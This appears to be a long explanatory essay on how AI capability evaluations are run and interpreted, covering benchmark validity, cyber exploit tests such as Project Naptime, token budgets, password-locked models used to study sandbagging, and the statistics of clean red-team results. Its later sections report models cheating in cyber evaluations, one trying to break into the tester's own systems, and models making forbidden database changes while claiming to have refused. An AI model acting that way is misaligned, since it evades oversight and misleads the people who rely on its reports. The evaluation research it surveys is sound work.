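### What 445 benchmarks measure

Whether a test of reasoning should include long sums is a question of construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmarks handle such questions. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, which 29 experts checked, keeping 445. The experts recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what evidence supported its claims.

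About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. These percentages are approximate because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

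Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K:

| Recommendation | Their assessment of GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Clear, but it should separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure only that | Arithmetic mistakes also lower the score; models could give a formula for software to evaluate |
| Choose representative questions | The writers used varied starting points; reworded questions would help |
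| Explain the limits of reused material | The questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | It needs a secret set of questions and a marker that makes leaks easier to detect |
| Compare models statistically | The sample is large, and the original paper reports variation between runs |
| Analyse the errors | The original paper did not do this |
| Justify the test | It should explain how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

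They conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid test of school mathematics. Its scores mislead when people treat them as a measure of logical reasoning. Scores on harder tests can mislead in a similar way. AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a good score does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

Researchers can use statistics to check part of whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should be more closely related to each other than to scores on tests of other abilities. If every test ranks the models in nearly the same order, the mathematics tests may be measuring something more general, such as model size.

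### Do scores carry over to real work?

In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well models do real tasks. His first reason is that developers aim for high scores, which makes the scores less informative, much as coaching someone for an IQ test makes the result less predictive of other performance. He cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 scored 65% on published physics questions and 26% on newly generated ones. His second reason is that few benchmarks come with evidence that high scorers do better at useful work, since machines may not need intelligence for tasks that require it in people, as chess showed.

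Fodor also argued that language models rely on superficial patterns and often fail when a problem changes. He doubted that reasoning models, which are trained on step-by-step solutions, would fix this. GSM-Symbolic was part of his evidence, and the later analyses have weakened that evidence. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 score only slightly lower on altered problems, which also counts against his prediction.

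Success at real work is a better test of his argument, because such work often has no published answer to memorise. The AI-designed genomes that produced 16 working viruses are one example, though they came from specially trained models used by experts. General models now help with research too. Długosz and colleagues used coding agents to help build the software for their study of GSM-Symbolic. These successes are hard to explain if models have learned little beyond how to pass tests.

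They don't show that a particular score predicts performance on a particular kind of work. The virus-recovery studies suggest that a model that helps people write better plans may not help them do the laboratory work. Fodor is therefore right on the narrower point that someone has to check each benchmark against the work it is supposed to predict. ADeLe, a method that rates what each task requires, is one attempt to make such predictions.

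## Project Naptime: a cyber test score raised from 5% to 100% on the same model

In 2024, security researchers at Google retested GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, on a set of hacking exercises where it had averaged 0.05 out of 1. They gave it tools, let it reason at length and allowed it several attempts, and its average rose to 1.00. Later writers have cited the case as an example of under-elicitation, but the two figures are easy to misread.

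### Meta's test

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) described a set of security tests Meta built for language models. Some measured whether a model could exploit flaws in small programs. Software generated most of the programs at random, so models could not have memorised them, and produced a working solution for each to ensure that every task was solvable.

One group of tasks involved buffer overflows. A buffer is a block of memory that a program reserves for data. If the program accepts more data than the buffer can hold, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker can use this to change values they should not be able to change. In Meta's tasks, the model had to find an input that changed a particular number. It earned half a mark for changing the number at all and a full mark for changing it to a value in a set range.

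GPT-4 Turbo's 0.05 was therefore an average mark, not the share of tasks it solved. A model that got half marks on one task in ten and zero on the rest would get the same score. Most of the other models scored zero. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence, though they expected models' cyber abilities to grow as their coding improved.

### What Google's researchers changed

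Glazunov and Brand (2024) worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in software. They thought Meta's set-up was unrealistically hard. The model received a program's source code and had to reply at once in a fixed format, without first writing out its reasoning or running any code. A human expert would form a guess, test it and revise it.

They had been building a scaffold called Naptime, named that because it might let them take naps while it did their work. With Naptime, a model could write out its reasoning, look up parts of the code, run short scripts to do calculations, and use a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps, so the model could see why one input had failed and adjust the next. When the model reported success, separate software checked the claim. Naptime also made several separate attempts at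 each task, because models explored different ideas inefficiently within a single attempt.

These are the average marks on the buffer-overflow tasks:

| Model | Meta's published score | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
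| Gemini 1.5 Flash | not tested | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo reached 1.00 within ten attempts. Repetition explains little of this gain. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt raised the score to 0.20, and every success earned only half a mark, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with further attempts. A single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71. Most of the gain must have come from the tools, the room to reason and the feedback, but the researchers introduced these together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

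GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited from the better set-up, which revealed a wide gap between two GPT models that had looked almost equally weak on Meta's test. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to use several tools in sequence. Unclear instructions also lowered the smaller models' scores. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's said that the task required exploiting a flaw, and adding one sentence to say so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72 with 20 attempts.

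In a second group of tasks, the model had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with 20 Naptime attempts, but part of that increase did not come from elicitation. Glazunov and Brand had added software that detects memory errors more reliably, and this alone doubled the model's score on one attempt with Meta's prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32. They also found an easy way to crash some of the programs that Meta had not intended. After they removed it, the Naptime score fell to 0.55, compared with 0.32 for 20 attempts with Meta's prompt.

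### How far repeated attempts can raise a score

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt therefore has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. It takes 59 attempts to reach 95%.

Attempts are not independent when the same cause can spoil all of them. If a model misunderstands a task in the same way every time, the twentieth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. The formula also doesn't work on an average across tasks. A model that always solves five tasks out of 100 and never solves the others averages 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 20. Repeated attempts helped GPT-4 Turbo, but less than the formula predicts. Its score of 0.02 with Meta's prompt came entirely from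 half marks, so it half-solved about 4% of the tasks on one attempt. The formula would predict about 56% after 20 attempts, but the actual figure was about 40%.

The formula can also give a figure that is too low, because a model that keeps notes on what failed may be more likely to succeed on later attempts than on its first.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by several governments in which two open models each made ten attempts at 79 hacking tasks from the InterCode benchmark. One model had both successes and failures on 39 of the tasks, and the other on 45, so a single attempt would often have given the wrong impression. But repeating a task does not correct for faults in the test itself. Both models failed one task all ten times, probably because the test computer could not download a file. Another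 task's instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts.

### What a full score did not show

GPT-4 Turbo's score of 1.00 means it solved all of these exercises within ten attempts. The programs were short, always contained a flaw and took their input in a known way. Glazunov and Brand pointed out that much of real security research consists of finding the right place to look in a large system and working out what an attacker could control there. They thought the tools needed substantial progress before making a real difference to a security researcher's daily work.

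Meta's conclusion about the threat may therefore have been right, even though its test was weak evidence for it. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) accepts that the model had no dangerous cyber capabilities but argues that Meta's results could not rule them out.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude more broadly in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no test result can serve as an upper bound on a model's capability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of it. They treat the 0.05 and 0.71 as shares of flaws exploited, which overlooks the half marks, but their argument does not depend on this. They also allow that tests could in principle rule out misuse if testers got more out of a model than an attacker could, for instance by training it further on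 the dangerous task. They doubt that current testers manage this.

Project Zero soon followed Naptime with Big Sleep, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program, which its developers fixed before release (Willison, 2024). Finding a flaw in real software is better evidence of practical value than the exercises were, although expert researchers were running the system.

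### One Claude model, two testers

Score gaps of this kind also appear when two organisations test the same model. METR built RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks. According to Stein-Perlman, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a subset of RE-Bench when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24. Changing the tester moved the score by 0.30, ten times as much as changing the model. Anyone who compared Anthropic's score for the new model with METR's score for the old one would have concluded that Claude had got much worse.

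Anthropic stated that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, which is plausible, but other differences in the set-up could explain part of the gap. The cause is clearer in another of his examples. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

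Newer models have since scored near the top of RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.97, but this score can't be compared with the earlier ones because the page marks each run as a pass or a fail.

### Do cyber scores level off with a larger budget?

Naptime limited each attempt to 16 steps. Testers now often limit tokens instead. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that, until late 2025, raising such limits rarely changed cyber test results, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. AISI and the security company Irregular then tried much higher limits, which at AISI meant 50 million tokens per attempt. Software summarised the earlier work when it grew too long for the model to take in. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, and raising the limit from 10 million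 to 50 million let them solve a further 8% or so of AISI's tasks.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

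Even so, a determined attacker could afford this. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average. At that price, a model that succeeded on one run in 20 would succeed about once for every $200 spent. Testers have to spend more, because they run many tasks several times each.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper by AISI researchers, reports that all ten models tested on 71 cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, a model counted as improving if it gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, which is only 0.3 points for the last doubling. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing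 a large share of the steps.

Weaker models can level off much sooner. The two open models in the governments' joint exercise gained almost nothing beyond one million tokens. A model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily have succeeded with more. On Cybench, a harder set of 40 hacking exercises, one of the two models ran out in 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling its limit from 2.5 million to five million tokens hardly helped. Seah and colleagues found that this model repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of its runs across the two benchmarks.

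In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), the agents that used the most tokens did not reliably do best. This seems to point the same way, but the study compared ten different models, and we can learn little from a weak model that uses many tokens about how a strong one would do with a larger allowance. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares budgets more directly. On a hard version of Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of tasks with a $0.80 spending limit and 86.4% with a $2.10 limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools, so a larger budget would not have changed its score.

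The best way to divide a token budget between runs may also have changed since Naptime. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The short runs did better on average, but newer models benefited less from them. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run on TerminalBench, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer.

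Token budgets also affect estimates of progress. AISI often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the longest task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Across models released over the previous year, AISI found that horizons grew about 60% faster when it measured them with the larger budget.

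AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for some tests because, without it, the latest models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. The low limit lets AISI compare models, but the scores understate what an attacker with more money could do.

### Passes that overstate skill

A model can also pass a test without having the skill it is meant to measure. The easy crash in Meta's programs was a mistake in the tasks, but models sometimes break the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, and all five models that AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating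 cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others probed the testing software for the answer or attacked systems outside the task, including the one they were running on. In one case, a setup error by AISI made a task impossible to solve. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

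The percentages count attempts to cheat, not false passes. AISI staff read transcripts to catch cheating before they publish capability scores, and they know of no case in which cheating inflated a published result. However, the language model they used to count attempts may have missed some. Asking the models was not a reliable check, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

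Repeated attempts make this problem worse. If a model tries to cheat in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it tries at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If testers count one success in ten as a pass, the model can pass by cheating successfully once without being noticed. Testers who allow many attempts to avoid underestimating a model therefore have to check the transcript of every success before counting it.

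## Models with a deliberately hidden skill: testing the elicitation methods themselves

GPT-4 Turbo got full marks with Naptime, so there was nothing left to elicit on that test. On most tests, nobody knows the best score a model could reach, so trying elicitation methods on ordinary models doesn't show how much those methods miss. Some researchers have instead built models with a skill that appears only under a condition they chose. They know how well such a model can perform, so they can check which methods bring out that performance.

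### A skill behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to copy a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without the password.

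The score with the password is the ceiling for elicitation. If a locked model scores 20% without the password, 70% with it and 60% after elicitation, the method has recovered (60 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 80%, of the hidden performance. The password was a short sentence that gave no help with the task, so the skill it brought out must already have been in the model.

Greenblatt and colleagues first tried fine-tuning the locked models on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. They used four main tasks and models that were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters.

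| Task | Problems | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Often one |
| Mathematics problems | 12,500 | Often one |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | A few brought a large gain, but no number reached the ceiling |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | 15,439 | A few hundred |

MMLU probably needed more demonstrations because each one contains so little information. The right choice among four options carries at most two bits, whereas a written solution gives the model a detailed example of a good answer.

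Training on demonstrations of one kind of problem often restored performance on other kinds too. For example, training on a single branch of mathematics, or a single level of difficulty, restored performance on the rest. Such training usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject.

### Weaker teachers and rewards

Good demonstrations are not always available, so Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their full ability, no matter how many of its answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore saw a weakness in Anthropic's dangerous-skill tests of Claude 3, which had relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

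They then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This requires a person or program to recognise correct answers, but nobody has to write them. In one version, expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems, software kept the 64 best answers, and the model trained on those. The researchers repeated this 50 times.

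A small initial success rate can grow quickly under this procedure. If the model solves 1% of the problems, it produces about six correct answers, which make up about 10% of the 64 it trains on. If training then raises its success rate to 10%, the next round produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the set. But the model has nothing to learn from until it produces a correct answer, and if it solves only one problem in a million, it has about a 3% chance of producing any in all 50 rounds.

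Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill at writing programs and explaining errors, provided the locked model already performed well enough. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which could solve hardly any of the problems. It failed when the locked model produced random text. Training first on a few answers of middling quality often helped, because reinforcement learning then had more successes to reinforce.

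### The Elicitation Game and its successors

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game*. They used password-locked models and "circuit-broken" models, which had extra training meant to make the hidden skill harder to recover. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out the skill, but activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the network as it runs, could not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

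Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, ran several methods on the Elicitation Game's models. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly, averaged over five runs for every method that changes the model's parameters:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
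|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the start of the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Put five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Add random noise to the parameters | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tune a small set of added parameters | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tune the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adjust selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

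"Base" and "instruct" are two versions of the same Mistral model, and the instruct version is trained to follow instructions. Attention heads are the parts of a network that combine information from different places in the text. Niyigaba and colleagues picked the heads whose links with related heads weakened most when the model did badly, and trained small adjustments to only those heads.

Simple prompts did about as well as any other method, or better, on both password-locked models, while ordinary fine-tuning did poorly. This looks like the opposite of what Greenblatt and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is the number and kind of demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main experiments, with multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for that format.

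The best method also depends on the model. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to answer MMLU questions wrongly and then tried to overcome the instruction. With five solved examples in the prompt, one Mistral model scored only 15.6%, but fine-tuning on four demonstrations raised it to 68.1%. Qwen3-32B did better with the solved examples (73.0%) than with fine-tuning (63.6%). Its fine-tuned scores had a standard deviation of 19 points across five runs, so a single run could have been very misleading.

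Le and colleagues returned to activation steering and found out why it had failed. The activity at one layer of a network is a long list of numbers, *h*. They compared this activity when the model was locked and unlocked, and found a direction *v* along which the two states differed. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount along *v*. Le and colleagues set the position along *v* to its unlocked value *t*, whatever it had been before:

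*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*

In one small model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way between them, and then rose sharply. Moving the position from −28 to zero, nearly a third of the way, recovered only 26% of the hidden performance. A method can therefore move a model toward the unlocked state with little visible effect on its accuracy.

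With this change, steering recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance on 11 password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. It recovered 94% and 99% on the Elicitation Game's two password-locked Mistral models but failed on circuit-broken ones. However, Le and colleagues used the password to record the unlocked state. Niyigaba and colleagues point out that a tester who knows the password has no need for elicitation. They used the partly written answer instead, so their comparison is closer to a real tester's situation.

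### From an artificial lock to an ordinary failure

These results are useful to a tester only if locked models resemble ordinary models that fail to show a skill. There are several reasons to think an artificial lock is easier to undo than an ordinary failure. One is that Greenblatt and colleagues added the lock to a model that already had the skill, and such late training may change little of the model's internal workings. To check, they trained tiny models on a toy task and locked some of them from the start. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked later, though the total was still small.

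The locks were also fragile, since even training on the weak model's bad answers slightly improved the locked model on two of the four main tasks. The researchers had trained most of the models to be especially good at the task before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to recover than an ordinary neglected skill. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about unintentional failures than about deliberate ones. A model that underperformed deliberately might also resist the training, which these experiments don't test.

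On the other hand, an ordinary failure may be easier to fix, since nobody has trained the model to hide anything. The model may have misread the instructions or used the wrong format. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters in ordinary models. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. This suggests that the models already had much of the skill. But full fine-tuning is only the best result the researchers obtained, so it isn't a known ceiling like the score with a password.

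Which method works also depends on why the model fails. Le and colleagues found that a direction that unlocked a model on school science questions also unlocked its hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects. But the direction for a model with a fine-tuned lock did not work on a model that had only been told to answer wrongly. If two artificial causes differ this much, success against one is weak evidence that a method will work against a natural cause that nobody has identified. A method's failure is more informative, because if it can't recover a skill known to be present, finding nothing in an ordinary model should not reassure anyone.

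Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested larger models, including two locked ones built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Prompting was unreliable, and different models responded to different prompts. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored full performance on every task where a locked model had been underperforming, but the demonstration had to be relevant. One model was locked only on InterCode, the set of hacking exercises, and demonstrations from other tests did not improve its hacking score. Taylor and colleagues warn that real cases may be harder to elicit than password-locked models.

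### Did training reveal the skill or teach it?

Fine-tuning can also raise a score above the one the password unlocks, which was supposed to be the ceiling. The password raised the InterCode model's score by 13 percentage points, but fine-tuning on one demonstration raised it by about 35. Models with no lock also improved, including one that gained ten points on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The models may have had skills that earlier prompts missed, or they may have learned something new.

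A model can learn to pass a test from very little training data. After training on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, most models won nearly every time. Their opponent always made the same replies, so they could win by repeating the moves they had seen.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning. Before the model trains on each example, they record how badly it predicts the correct answer, in bits. They add up these figures and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

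excess description length = (*ℓ₁* + *ℓ₂* + … + *ℓₙ*) − *nL*

Here *ℓᵢ* is the number of bits for example *i*, and *L* is the finished model's average on new examples. Suppose two models both start at 2 bits per answer and end at 0.1. One reaches 0.1 after a single example, so its excess is 1.9 bits. The other improves steadily over 100 examples, so its excess is about 95 bits. The first model probably already had the skill, while the second probably learned it from the examples. But as the tic-tac-toe result showed, one example can sometimes teach everything a test requires.

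The difference between bringing out a skill and teaching it affects who could use it. Someone with little data or money may be able to bring out a skill the model already has, but teaching a new one usually takes more of both. If users can only prompt a model, a score that depends on newly taught skill overstates what they can get from it. The score is more relevant if they can download the model and do the same training themselves.

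Greenblatt and colleagues say their method does not measure gains from tools or scaffolds. A model trained on perfect demonstrations but unable to run code might therefore still miss most of what Naptime found.

### Skills that nobody can demonstrate

Barnett and Thiergart object that fine-tuning cannot bring out skills beyond human ability, because nobody can write the demonstrations. A model might be able to find a kind of security flaw that no person has thought of, but testers would have no examples to train it on. Taylor and colleagues took their demonstrations from a stronger Claude model, which would not be possible when testing the strongest existing model.

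Human demonstrations can be a poor guide even before models surpass people. Redwood Research's post *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that models often succeed by different means than people do. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. Training such an agent to work like a person could make it perform worse.

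The usual reply is to reward good results instead. For example, the software that checked Naptime's answers could supply the reward in training, so nobody would have to write a demonstration. Greenblatt and colleagues found that rewards can take a model well beyond its visible performance, but only if the model occasionally succeeds and the reward identifies success correctly. When they rewarded programs based on GPT-3.5's ratings, the locked model learned faster at first but eventually got worse, because the programs GPT-3.5 rated highest were not always correct.

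Experiments on ordinary models gave similar results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a small Llama base model mostly failed to improve when trained with few examples, unreliable rewards or rewards based on its own answers. It learned substantially only after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and did best when it had also had further general training. In this case, rewards did not remove the need for demonstrations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) suggests that demonstrations may not always be needed, because its method uses no human labels and matched or exceeded human supervision on a variety of tasks.

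The reply is weakest where checking an answer is slow or dangerous, as it can be with a laboratory protocol. Human judges can partly compensate by spending more time than the model did. Redwood Research gives the example of a person who takes a week to assess what an AI agent produced in five minutes. This should help with models that are somewhat better than people, but a judge who can't recognise a good answer may reward a persuasive one.

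Experiments with password-locked models can't show how well elicitation methods would work for skills far beyond human ability. Researchers can hide only a skill they have already elicited, so the highest performance these experiments can test for is always one that someone has already observed.

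## No successes in 520 trials: what a clean result can prove

When testers try to get an ordinary model to do a dangerous task and every attempt fails, they don't know whether the model has the skill, as they would if researchers had deliberately hidden it there. They can calculate an upper limit on how often the model would succeed in more attempts of the same kind. But whether the model could help anyone do the task also depends on who else might try and what methods they would use.

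### How often could the model still succeed?

Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The last column below shows what an attacker could expect from 1,000 attempts if the model's true success rate equals the limit.

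| Trials, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 99.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But testers who want 95% confidence that this attacker has at most a 1% chance of succeeding even once need about 300,000 trials with no successes, or 300 for every attempt the attacker can make.

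Doctors face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a bad reaction. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that observing no events does not mean the risk is zero.

After one trial without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is 95%, so one clean run rules out very little. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks in simulated business software, repeated each task at least eight times, and checked the database for damage after every run. No model caused damage on every run of any task. In the first group of models, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage at least once, and a single run of one of these was clean 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 made a change without the required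 approval in five of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem.

Khurdi measured conduct rather than capability, but the arithmetic is the same. He also found that models from one family sometimes made the forbidden change while stating that they had refused. Testers who read only the transcripts would have recorded those runs as clean.

### How much should a clean result change our minds?

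Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers tests that send a model harmful requests and count the harmful replies. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. She compares two hypotheses, a risky model that gives harmful replies at rate *pᵤ* and an acceptable one with a lower rate *pₛ*. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is risky by the likelihood ratio

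Λ = ((1 − *pᵤ*) / (1 − *pₛ*))^*n*

If a risky model succeeds on 0.1% of prompts and a safer one on 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 after 520 prompts with no successes. This result would lower the probability that the model is risky from 50% to only 44%, because both models would probably pass. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is about 0.07, and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

Kaur calculates how many prompts a clean result must cover to meet various standards. For standards that involve odds, she compares the risky rate with half that rate.

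| Standard | Risky rate 1% | Risky rate 0.1% | Risky rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep a risky model's chance of passing below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is risky, and thinks releasing a risky model would be 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, should use the last row.

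If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the risky rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other evidence for harms this rare, though she does not claim that any particular harm is this rare. This threshold depends on her assumed budget, and a million prompts would lower it tenfold. At the $10 per run that AISI reported for its long cyber tests, 100,000 runs would cost about $1 million. A large company could afford that, but writing that many independent tasks would be harder.

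Test prompts often come in families of near-copies, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent prompts by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

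Kaur finds that, if a risky model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong as the evidence from a single harmful reply. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful replies. Her finding does not mean that a clean test can outweigh proof that a model can do something dangerous.

A model can have a dangerous capability without giving harmful replies. One that knows how to make a pathogen but refuses every request gets a clean result. Kaur separates capability from harmful replies, and writes that one reproducible success is strong evidence that some method can bring out a harmful answer, while a clean result from ordinary prompts is almost no evidence against it, however many prompts are used.

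A skilled team's failure to get a harmful answer can be much more informative than a clean result on a fixed test. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team gets a harmful answer from 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is risky fall to a ninth of what they were. If each prompt in a fixed test had a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer from a risky model and a 0.05% chance from an acceptable one, the test would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to lower the odds as much. The team's whole attempt counts as one trial, even if it sent a hundred prompts, because each prompt built on the replies to earlier ones.

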